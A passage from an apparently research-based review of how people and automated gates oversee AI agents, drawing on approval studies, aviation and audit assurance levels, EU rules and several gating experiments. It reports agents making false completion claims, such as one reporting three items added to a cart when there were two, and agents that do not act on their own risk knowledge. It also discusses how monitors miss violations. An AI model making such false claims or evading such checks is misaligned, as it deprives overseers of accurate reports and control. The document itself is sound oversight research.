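The third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked only about 40% of the bad actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and they then approved 67% of the bad actions they saw, compared with 40% in the first group. It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. Perhaps they felt that the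 rules already gave them some protection.

Inattention doesn't fully explain the low blocking rates. The bad action approved most often, by 88% of the first group, was calling the airport to confirm a flight. The task didn't authorize the call, but a traveler might well have welcomed it. Yan therefore distinguishes what the task authorized, which alone determined the scores, from what a participant was happy to allow.

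### Whether review goes where the stakes are

If people can read only a few prompts carefully, those prompts should be about the actions that could do the most harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the few sources of data on how review is distributed. Claude classified nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's API. It judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% had a human involved in some way.

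The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. A human could also count as involved without inspecting the action. But Anthropic couldn't see reviews that customers carried out later in their own systems.

Apparent human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also give them more complex tasks.

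But a complex task isn't necessarily high-stakes. An agent can write a compiler in an isolated folder where every mistake is reversible, while a one-line edit can take a payment system offline. The data don't show that people concentrate their review on high-stakes actions, because Anthropic didn't publish the rate of human involvement for irreversible actions alone. The 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement could include all of the irreversible ones or none. The nearest available measure weakly suggests the opposite.

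The 0.8% figure suggests that they could. At this rate, an agent that made 500 calls would need approval for about four. But the operator would need a reliable way to identify those four in advance, and Claude's classifications of logged calls don't show how well a program could do this.

In Claude Code, newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose over a similar range of experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That works well when an action can be undone, but stepping in after the agent has sent an email is too late.

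Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on). In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at one Anthropic customer, the software company Gusto, says he leaves auto mode and verifies each call by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. Engineers at two other companies make an exception to auto mode for messages to other people. Anthropic selected these accounts for its own website, and they don't include error rates.

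This advice rests on judgment, because nobody has yet measured how many errors people catch through occasional, deliberate review. In the trial where people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, they were answering prompts in the middle of other work. Spending ten minutes reading a database change before it runs is a different task, and the reviewer may know things about the system that the classifier doesn't. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

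### Judging finished work

Approval data can't show how well people detect a false completion claim, which they have to do after the work is done. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a defect. The instructions warned participants that these tests covered only basic functionality.

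Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator therefore can't identify weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance from a list of charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. By following what participants did in all 71 cases, Dissanayake and colleagues could locate where the reviews failed:

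1. In 65 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests.
2. In 40, they checked something related to the particular requirements of the task.
3. In 35, this produced evidence of the defect.
4. In 30, they recognized what the evidence meant.
5. In 26, they then fixed the defect. (They fixed two more by other routes.)

The biggest loss came between the first two steps. People did check, but often by rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found a related checking habit among professional developers, some of whom treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

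Feedback may help reviewers fix more defects. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better targeted but not more frequent. Practice may explain some of this improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came directly after a task with a failed test, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds, people will tend to get worse at reviewing an agent that is usually right.

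Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied agents that use a web browser. In an early session, an agent ordering a pizza reported that it had added three items to the shopping cart. The participant read this in the log and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Looking at the cart would have revealed the false success.

In the final experiment, 12 employees of a technology company judged whether an agent's answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Each participant used both the standard log and a new display that listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met them and linked each one to the evidence. Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the standard log and 77% with the new display.

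The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. But their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The requirements came from the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly treated one as met, the display gave it a green check mark.

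| Study | What people reviewed | How common bad cases were | Bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | Commands, before they ran | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Actions, before they ran | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | Actions, before they ran | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, every action | Actions, before they ran | 39% | 60% |
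| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code that passed its tests | 33% of tasks (another 33% failed a test) | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Finished answers | 50% | 54% |

The lowest catch rate comes from the only study in which bad cases were rare. The studies differ in many other ways, so rarity may not be the cause. But it is a reason to expect reviewers of completion claims, most of which are true, to do worse than the two laboratory studies of finished work suggest. Even at a 39% catch rate, the $4 human review in the earlier cost example would be worth its cost once the stakes reached about $1,900, compared with $960 at the assumed 80%.

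Which cases a person reviews can matter as much as how well they review them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39% of its work and the other 30%.

### Independent and prompted checks

Hospitals have much longer experience with second checks, and many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, such as by asking, "This is 5 milliliters, right?"

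For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses at a children's hospital giving 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these. Nurses complied almost every time, but 92.5% of the required checks were primed and only 1% were independent. The researchers found no significant difference in errors between doses where nurses completed the required double check and those where they skipped it or left it incomplete. Because so few checks were independent, the study provides little evidence about how well independent checks work.

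Where the double check was optional, doses that received one had fewer errors. Nurses may have checked more seriously when they chose to do it, but those who chose to may also have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking medicines and found too little evidence to conclude that it reduces errors or harm compared with a check by one person. A rule requiring a second signature can therefore have almost perfect compliance without a measurable benefit, although double-checking may still work in some cases.

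A reviewer who reads "your refund of $245 has been processed" before opening any records is in the same position as the primed nurse. People also tend to accept an automated system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence, which researchers call automation bias. Dissanayake and colleagues review decades of research in which people monitored automation less closely when it was usually reliable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work in which developers also skipped critical review of AI-written code and rated it as more secure than code written by people, despite evidence to the contrary.

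Adding a person can make the final decision worse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. This can happen when people overrule a system that is right or defer to one that is wrong.

In an independent check of a refund, the reviewer would get the order, the returns policy and the customer's messages, but not the agent's report. The reviewer would work out the right amount and look up what the payment system recorded before comparing both with the agent's claim. None of the studies of AI agents tested this. It would take longer than approving a summary, so a shop could do it only for large refunds and a random sample of the rest.

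## How other industries set levels of checking

A shop might review only its large refunds by hand because mistakes on those lose the most money. Several industries apply the same principle through formal rules. Before work starts, someone grades each item by the harm its failure could cause, and the grade determines how much evidence of correctness the engineers or auditors must produce.

### Aircraft software

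Software on commercial aircraft normally has to follow DO-178C, a set of guidelines that aviation authorities have recognized since 2013. A separate safety assessment first identifies the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft. That effect determines the software's level, from A to E, and the level determines which objectives the developers have to meet. One objective is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements.

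| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Highest acceptable failure rate, per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Parts of the code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | 33 | Every condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
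| D | Minor | – | 26 | 5 | No set share, but tests must cover every requirement |
| E | None | – | 0 | 0 | None |

The counts come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Other published counts of the objectives that need independence are three lower at levels A to D. Independence means that someone who didn't develop the item verifies it.

In DO-178C, moving from level B to level A adds only two objectives, but twelve more objectives have to be met with independence. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the standard's unstated reasoning and found that everything level A adds is meant to increase confidence in the evidence.

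The required test coverage also rises with the level. Suppose a program is meant to pay a refund if the return is on time and the item is undamaged, or if a manager has approved it. The programmer mistakenly wrote "or" instead of "and", so the program pays if any one of the three conditions holds.

- *Statement coverage* (level C) requires the tests to run every line at least once. One valid return may be enough to run the line that pays the refund.
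- *Decision coverage* (level B) also requires a case in which the program refuses. A late return of a damaged item without approval would do, and the faulty program handles it correctly.
- *Modified condition/decision coverage* (level A) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This forces a test with a late, undamaged item and no approval. The faulty program pays this refund, which reveals the mistake.

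For three conditions, the last method needs about four tests, while trying every combination would take eight. With ten conditions, it needs about 11 instead of 1,024.

The target of one failure in a billion hours comes from a rough calculation. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, imagines 100 aircraft of one type that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and none should ever happen in the whole fleet, each can occur at most about once in a billion hours.

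### Industrial safety systems

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target range for failures:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for a system that rarely has to act | Dangerous failures per hour, for a system in frequent or constant use |
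|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the dividing line between the two columns at one demand a year.

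To choose a level, engineers compare the risk without the safety system to the risk they can tolerate. If a tank would burst once every ten years without protection, and the plant can tolerate one burst in 20,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3. When good numbers aren't available, engineers can use a chart like the one in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* to find the level from how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether they could avoid the harm and how likely it is.

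IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems, software and hardware, has four integrity levels. The levels depend on both the consequence of an error and its likelihood, so an infrequent but catastrophic error can belong at level 3 while a frequent but negligible one belongs at level 2. Each level requires a minimum set of verification tasks. At the higher levels, the verifiers generally plan their own tests instead of only reviewing the developer's.

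IEEE 1012 also defines independence more strictly than DO-178C. For the most critical systems, it describes verification by a separate organization with its own methods, management and budget. A colleague of the developer could meet DO-178C's definition, but would still report to a manager who wants the product to ship.

### Financial audits

Auditors look for material errors in a company's accounts, not every error. An error is material if it could reasonably influence someone who relies on the accounts. A common starting point for the threshold is 5% of profit before tax, which is $100,000 for a company with a profit of $2 million. Auditors have to consider errors together as well as individually, because one false refund of $245 is far below this threshold but 500 of them come to $122,500.

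The audit risk model divides the chance of missing a material error into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises in the first place. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it too. The auditor can assess the first two but can directly change only the third, so the useful form of the equation is

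detection risk = acceptable audit risk / (inherent risk × control risk)

Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, and assesses inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. The acceptable detection risk is then 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the company's checks turn out to be useless, control risk rises to 100% and the acceptable detection risk falls to 6.25%.

This determines how much work the auditor does. Suppose a material error would mean at least 3% of invoices are wrong. If there is such an error, a random sample of 69 invoices has less than a 12.5% chance of containing no wrong ones. Reducing that chance to 6.25% takes 92 invoices. If the company's checks were good enough to put control risk at 10%, a sample of 16 would be enough.

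Auditors often grade inherent risk in terms such as "high" and "low" because nobody can measure it precisely. A lower assessment can reduce the amount of testing, but international auditing standards still require auditors to test every material class of transactions directly.

### Steps that the schemes share

The schemes have four steps in common, although they carry them out differently:

1. They classify by consequence before the work starts. Otherwise, a team that had already done a certain amount of checking could choose the level that fits it.
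2. They specify the evidence. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, asks applicants to meet every objective for the assigned level and produce the records that demonstrate this.
3. They ask for more independence as the consequences get worse. Audits are the exception, because the law usually requires an outside auditor whatever the risk.
4. They record exceptions. From level C upward, aircraft developers have to justify any departure from their own requirements standards. Auditors list the errors that a client declines to correct and compare the total with the materiality threshold.

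Exceptions are hard to judge if nobody has recorded why a rule exists. DO-178B, the very similar predecessor of DO-178C, let developers replace a method if the new one met the "intent" of the objective. But Rushby points out that the guidelines rarely explain that intent. The level A coverage rule, for instance, also forces developers to write detailed requirements and helps them find code that can never run. A replacement that only tested the program thoroughly might lose both benefits.

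### Whether higher levels lead to fewer failures

In 2011, Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. He doubted that DO-178B was the only reason, because aircraft manufacturers also had long experience and a strong safety culture, investigated every accident and tested complete aircraft extensively. Companies don't publish their data on defects, so outsiders can't compare the failure rates of level A and level C software. Even with that data, the comparison would be hard to interpret because the two levels cover different kinds of software.

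It isn't obvious why meeting more objectives should reduce failures at all. The objectives concern whether the software is correct, while the targets are failure rates. Rushby connects the two with the idea that software might be perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure:

chance of failure = chance that the software is imperfect × chance that imperfect software fails

More evidence of correctness reduces the first factor, and testing reduces the second. Rushby estimated from several serious incidents that recent aircraft software might fail about once every 10 million hours, or more often. That is at least 100 times the target rate for level A. He thought whole-aircraft testing might account for a factor of 1,000, which would leave about a 1 in 10,000 chance that level A software is imperfect. These rough estimates suggest that the official targets overstate what the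 guidelines achieve.

Rushby also found that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. The guidelines seem to be good at making software meet its requirements, but they can't ensure that those requirements are correct.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fit this pattern. Software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its requirements specified. In its safety assessment, Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would react correctly. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, because the rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

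A scheme of levels therefore depends on classifying each system correctly. Holloway and Graydon warn that if critical software gets level D, developers are more likely to introduce serious errors and then miss them. A lower level also costs less, which gives developers an incentive to choose one. Engineers could justify a lower level for a safety system by claiming that the plant's ordinary control system almost never fails. Under IEC 61508, they can't claim that the control system has fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours unless it meets the standard itself.

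Another criticism is that levels measure effort instead of results. Rushby (2007) objects in *Scientific Certification* that nothing shows that the prescribed processes achieve the safety goals. Holloway and Graydon report that the people who write the guidelines generally agree that nearly all of DO-178C's objectives are needed, but agree little about why particular objectives belong to particular levels.

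### What carries over to agents

Engineers know what an autopilot is for when they classify it, whereas an agent chooses its actions as it works. But the agent can act only through its tools, which exist before it starts. An operator can therefore grade the tools and their limits instead of the tasks. Looking up an order could get the lowest grade, a refund of up to $300 the next, and a larger refund a higher one.

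A tool that can run any command has to be graded by the worst harm it could cause, as aircraft software is. An operator can lower that grade by limiting what the tool can access, for example by giving it a copy of the database instead of the live one.

Limits on each action aren't enough when there are thousands of actions. If 2% of 9,000 monthly refund claims are false, at $245 each, they total $44,100. An agent could also split a $900 refund into three of $300 and never trigger the stricter check. An operator should also set limits per order, per customer and per month, much as auditors add up small errors.

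A check also has to be more reliable if it is needed more often. A plant's shutdown system may have to act only once in several years, but if 5% of an agent's 10,000 monthly claims are false, the check has to catch 500 a month. Even if it missed only one in 1,000, the best result in the SIL 2 range, a false claim would get through about every two months. In Anthropic's permission trial, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands, which is slightly too many even for SIL 1.

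Frequent model releases are harder to accommodate. Rushby writes that new generations of aircraft arrive 10 to 20 years apart and that standards work best in fields that change slowly. The evidence for aircraft software applies to a specific version in a specific product. By the same standard, an agent would need new evidence whenever its model changed.

The audit risk model suggests what to do in the meantime. Suppose a shop accepts false claims in 0.1% of cases. Its current agent makes false claims in 5% of cases, and a gate misses 20% of them. The final check may then miss 0.001 / (0.05 × 0.2), or 10%, of the remaining false claims. When a new model arrives, the shop has no record of its errors. The most cautious assumption is that every claim is false, and the final check may then miss only 0.5%. As the shop collects labeled claims from the new model, it can relax the check. (Auditors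 apply the model to whole sets of accounts, so using it for single claims is an adaptation.)

Another approach is to gather evidence mainly about the parts of the system that don't change with the model. For example, an operator can apply the code-coverage rules for aircraft software to the code that limits refunds, which may be a few dozen lines long. Those rules don't work for the language model itself, because its decisions don't correspond to branches in a program.

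According to Rushby, a simple monitor also avoids the problem of shared errors, because it may be perfect, and a perfect monitor misses nothing, whatever the main system does. If an agent breaks a rule in 5% of runs, and the gate enforcing the rule has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that a violation gets through is at most 5% × 1%, or 0.05%.

The 1% is the level of doubt about the gate itself, not an error rate. A flawed gate could miss every violation of a certain kind. The argument also covers only the rule the gate enforces, and nobody could plausibly claim that a model judge might be perfect.

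Aviation also has a rule for automated checkers that replace other checks. DO-178B required relatively little evidence about verification tools, because developers didn't use them as a reason to skip other checks. DO-178C requires more when developers do use a tool that way. An operator could likewise use a model judge with little evidence of its reliability if people still review every case, but should demand much more before letting it replace that review.

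### What current rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

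In general, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action or verify each completion claim. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing an agent's model could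 count as a significant change if the original assessment didn't allow for it.

Providers of high-risk systems also have to monitor them after release. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the European Commission now has to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, instead of a binding template. The amended Act includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies, but the list only defines which systems an assessment body is qualified to assess. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside the high-risk category, so these duties wouldn't apply to it.

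The US standards agency NIST has documented the problems of monitoring without imposing any duties. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for its report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and workshop participants were often unsure what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. Records of the correct outcome, which an operator needs to measure false claims, are often late, expensive or unavailable. They also warn that human reviewers may be unable to keep up as systems grow, and they leave open how often to monitor and how to divide the work between people and automated checks.

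## Trials of policies that vary checking with the action

Aviation and auditing set the level of checking before the work starts. An agent's operator can also set it at each action, based on what the agent is about to do and how much evidence it already has. AMV-Guard, Wang and colleagues' decision rule for agents that act on stored memories, works this way. It checks an action's premises before the agent acts, so its results apply directly to preventing harm and only indirectly to completion claims.

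### How AMV-Guard chooses its checks

AMV-Guard ignores actions that only read data. For an action that would change something, it follows these steps:

1. It lists the facts the action depends on. A text message, for example, needs the right phone number and a working cellular connection. A language model proposes these premises, and fixed rules for each tool add others.
2. It estimates the chance that each stored fact is wrong, using a statistical model of features such as the fact's age, its source and the number of records that contradict it.
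3. For each available check, it calculates how much the result should improve the decision on average, minus the check's cost. It runs the most valuable check, updates its estimates and repeats the calculation.
4. If no single check is worth its cost, it looks for a useful pair.
5. When no further check is worthwhile, it lets the action proceed only if the expected loss is small enough and the chance of serious harm is at most 5%. Otherwise it declines.

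If the evidence strongly contradicts a premise, AMV-Guard returns the action to the agent, which can propose another or conclude that the task needs no further action.

In development tests, AMV-Guard let 100% of safe actions proceed when it looked for pairs of checks, but only 17% when it didn't. Single checks rarely seemed worth running, so without pairs it declined almost everything.

### Results in two simulated environments

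ToolSandbox simulates an assistant with access to contacts, messages and device settings. Wang and colleagues let an agent save facts to memory, changed some of them without telling it, and recorded the next action it proposed. The gate could assess 600 of these actions, two-thirds of which would have caused harm. Each policy ran three times, with different random errors in the checks each time.

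| Policy | Cases in which a harmful action got through | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an action went ahead | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Always verify | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Fixed choice of checks | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard's checks cost 33.9% less than those of a fixed policy, in units that the researchers assigned. The fixed policy used the same estimates but didn't revise its choice of checks as results came in.

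AMV-Guard approved an action in only 44.2% of cases, but it allowed every safe action the agent first proposed. Those actions accounted for a third of all cases, and in another 11% AMV-Guard approved an action after the agent had changed its plan. In 32% of cases, the agent finished without needing an approved action, and in 24%, AMV-Guard declined.

Verifying everything let so much harm through because the policy did not test whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It ran the available checks, starting with those that used the least of the budget, until it ran out of checks or budget. It then went ahead unless a premise remained unknown or uncovered. Suppose a stored fact has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a check that is right 70% of the time confirms it. The fact still has about a 16% chance of being wrong. A policy that counts it as verified will proceed, while AMV-Guard's 5% limit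 won't allow the action if the error would cause serious harm.

Verifying everything did better when more evidence was available. In a separate set of 2,000 constructed cases, it allowed harm in 0.55% of cases, compared with 1.2% for a simpler version of AMV-Guard, but its checks cost about 3.6 times as much.

The 0% miss rate in the main test rests on about 400 distinct harmful actions, so by the rule of three the true rate for similar cases could be as high as 0.75%. Harm still occurred in 7% of complete runs because the agent sometimes misunderstood the request or chose the wrong action, which checking stored facts can't prevent. The completion rate would have been a poor guide to safety. With no checks, the agent completed 68.2% of tasks and caused harm in 68.8% of runs, so at least 37% of runs were both successful and harmful.

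With two other models, AMV-Guard reduced the cost of checks by 42% and 59% compared with the fixed policy. In the second test, which used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the share of tasks completed also fell, from 74.8% to 70.2%.

The results were weaker in AppWorld, the benchmark of personal apps. Wang and colleagues transferred only AMV-Guard's decision rule there, with one combined premise and one combined check for each action. AMV-Guard cost 21.3% less than the fixed policy and let harm through in 7.9% of cases, compared with 8.4%, but 200 runs are too few to tell these two rates apart. It also completed fewer tasks (28.0%) than the fixed policy (30.5%) or an agent without checks (35.5%). Verifying everything had the lowest rate of harm (6.3%) but completed only 11% of tasks, which an operator who cares mainly about safety might still accept.

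### A direct test of stakes

Wang and colleagues also kept the action and the memories the same and changed only the size of the loss. They ran 500 cases at each of three levels and compared AMV-Guard with a version that ignored the loss.

| Loss | Cases AMV-Guard checked | Harmful actions it allowed | Cases checked when ignoring the loss | Harmful actions allowed when ignoring the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
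| Low | 0% | 0% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 15.8% | 64.2% | 15.8% | 64.2% |
| High | 62.8% | 0% | 15.8% | 64.2% |

When the loss was low, no error was serious enough to count as harmful. When the loss was high, taking it into account prevented all the harm, and the agent completed just as many safe actions. Checking more often wasn't enough, since policies that checked every case regardless of the loss still allowed harmful actions in 28% to 45% of high-loss cases.

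At the medium level, AMV-Guard did no better than the version that ignored the loss. The researchers counted errors at this level as harmful, but under the rule most were too small to justify a check. An operator who labels a high-stakes action as medium could therefore lose the whole benefit of accounting for the loss.

This is good evidence that a policy should account for stakes, at least when somebody has specified the losses correctly. The experiment varied how often AMV-Guard checked, not who or what did the checking, so it doesn't show which actions should get a coded check, a model judge or a human review.

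### Checking some steps of a coding task

Checks can also vary with the stage of a task. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 software-repair tasks with the model MiniMax-M2.7. At each checked step, the model wrote five possible next actions instead of one, then compared them and chose the best. Another model identified the current stage.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost compared with no checks |
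|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing the bug | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The difference between checking the closing steps and checking every fifth step is 1.6 percentage points, or eight tasks out of 500. Zou and colleagues ran each of these settings only once. The baseline is an average of three runs, which varied by about ±1.4 points. If the other settings vary as much, the difference between two single runs varies by about ±2 points, so a gap of 1.6 could easily be chance. They also tried five ways of selecting steps, and the best of five usually looks good partly through luck.

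Checking every step more than doubled the cost for an improvement too small to distinguish from zero. An operator can conclude that checking every step was poor value here, but not that the final steps are the best ones to check.

The full SWE-Verifier system uses a small trained model to score every proposed action. The agent writes alternatives only when the score is low, which happened at 3.4% of steps. Over repeated runs, the share of tasks solved rose from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions weren't in the small model's training data, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3%, at 1.13 times the cost. Similar gains with two models are better evidence than a single run, although both gains are only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The cost figures exclude the cost of running the small model, which reads every step.

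Checking can also disrupt the work. In another setting, the agent knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals, and it had to make each one different. It then solved only 69% to 70% of the tasks, a drop probably too large to be noise.

These checks all compare possible next actions rather than test whether a task is finished, so the results support selective checking in general more than any particular way of checking completion claims.

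### How agents spend a limited number of checks

An operator could let the agent decide what to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how well agents do this. An agent inherited six short memories about a business and could look up the source records for only two. One memory was a warning not to reuse a targeted discount because it had hurt customer retention. A later record had withdrawn the warning, but the agent would see this only if it checked that memory. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

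In the first run, agents checked the warning about one time in five, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated memory. Nakayashiki then used one of the two checks to look up the warning. With the same number of checks, the decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150. When the experiment was repeated on ten other models, they rose from 92 of 250 to 247 of 250.

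The agents had trouble choosing what to check, but little trouble using the evidence once they had it. When they chose to look up the right record, they made the approved decision all 32 times. When Nakayashiki removed only the warning from the memory, agents checked it 67% of the time, so a firm statement seems to have made the memory look settled.

Nakayashiki knew which warning was outdated, and an operator wouldn't, so the improvement is an estimate of what better choices could achieve, not the result of a usable policy. But a simple instruction worked nearly as well as this knowledge. When Nakayashiki told agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the actions they are considering, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to 150 of 150 in a test with three such memories. Showing the date of the latest record for every memory didn't clearly help.

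The test favored the instruction, because the outdated warning was about the action that had become tempting. The problem also shrank when agents could check more memories, and those that could check four of the six looked up the warning 89% of the time. The error in this study was a missed opportunity, since the agent obeyed a ban that no longer applied. If most bans are still valid, leaving them unchecked may be reasonable.

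*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) gives another reason not to leave the choice entirely to the agent. It reports that models are better at identifying a risky action than at avoiding it while they work. The paper therefore uses a separate call to the same model to review each proposed action before it runs. An operator could use a similar call to estimate the stakes.

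### Tiers of checks in two agent systems

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, describe a system for protecting agents from attacks. Each tool call passes through up to three tiers:

1. A set of rules gives the call a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the tool and its inputs. The system allows calls that score below 0.3 and blocks those that score 0.7 or more. Deleting a database scores 0.95.
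2. For scores in between, a model judge reads the call and the agent's recent reasoning and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain".
3. If the judge is uncertain, it gets a second question, which is whether the call came from the user's wishes or from an attacker's planted instructions.

In this design, the amount of checking depends more on uncertainty than on stakes. The most dangerous calls take the least effort to handle because the system blocks them automatically. This resembles the rule of declining without a check when the stakes are so high that a check would not change the decision.

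Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 simulated tasks, both with and without attacks. For the simplest agent design and one version of the model, the system reduced the rate of unsafe behavior from 51% to 29%, while the share of tasks that got a meaningful response fell from 95% to 94%. For a design with two cooperating agents, that share fell from 87% to 78%.

These figures are for the complete system, which also filters incoming text, limits the agent's tools and restores earlier states after an attack, so they don't isolate the effect of the three tiers. Adding a safety policy to the agent's prompt, with no other protection, reduced unsafe behavior to 41%, which was nearly half of the complete system's improvement.

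The VReAct pilot had only 47 runs, but it gives some support for starting with checks that take little compute. Fixed program logic made eight of the nine corrections that Afoud and Wu observed, without any extra model calls.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *AllPath*, report on a trading agent that ran for seven and a half weeks at live market prices, but without real money. It assigns checks by type of action:

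| Action | Check before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Stock order that the operator has marked for confirmation | Coded limits, then a person |
| Stop-loss or other automatic order | Coded limits |
| Closing an option position | Coded rules, but no limit on value, because closing reduces risk |
| Agent's change to its own trading rules | Coded checks, with a person's approval only in the first period |
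| Activating a strategy or changing the limits | A person |

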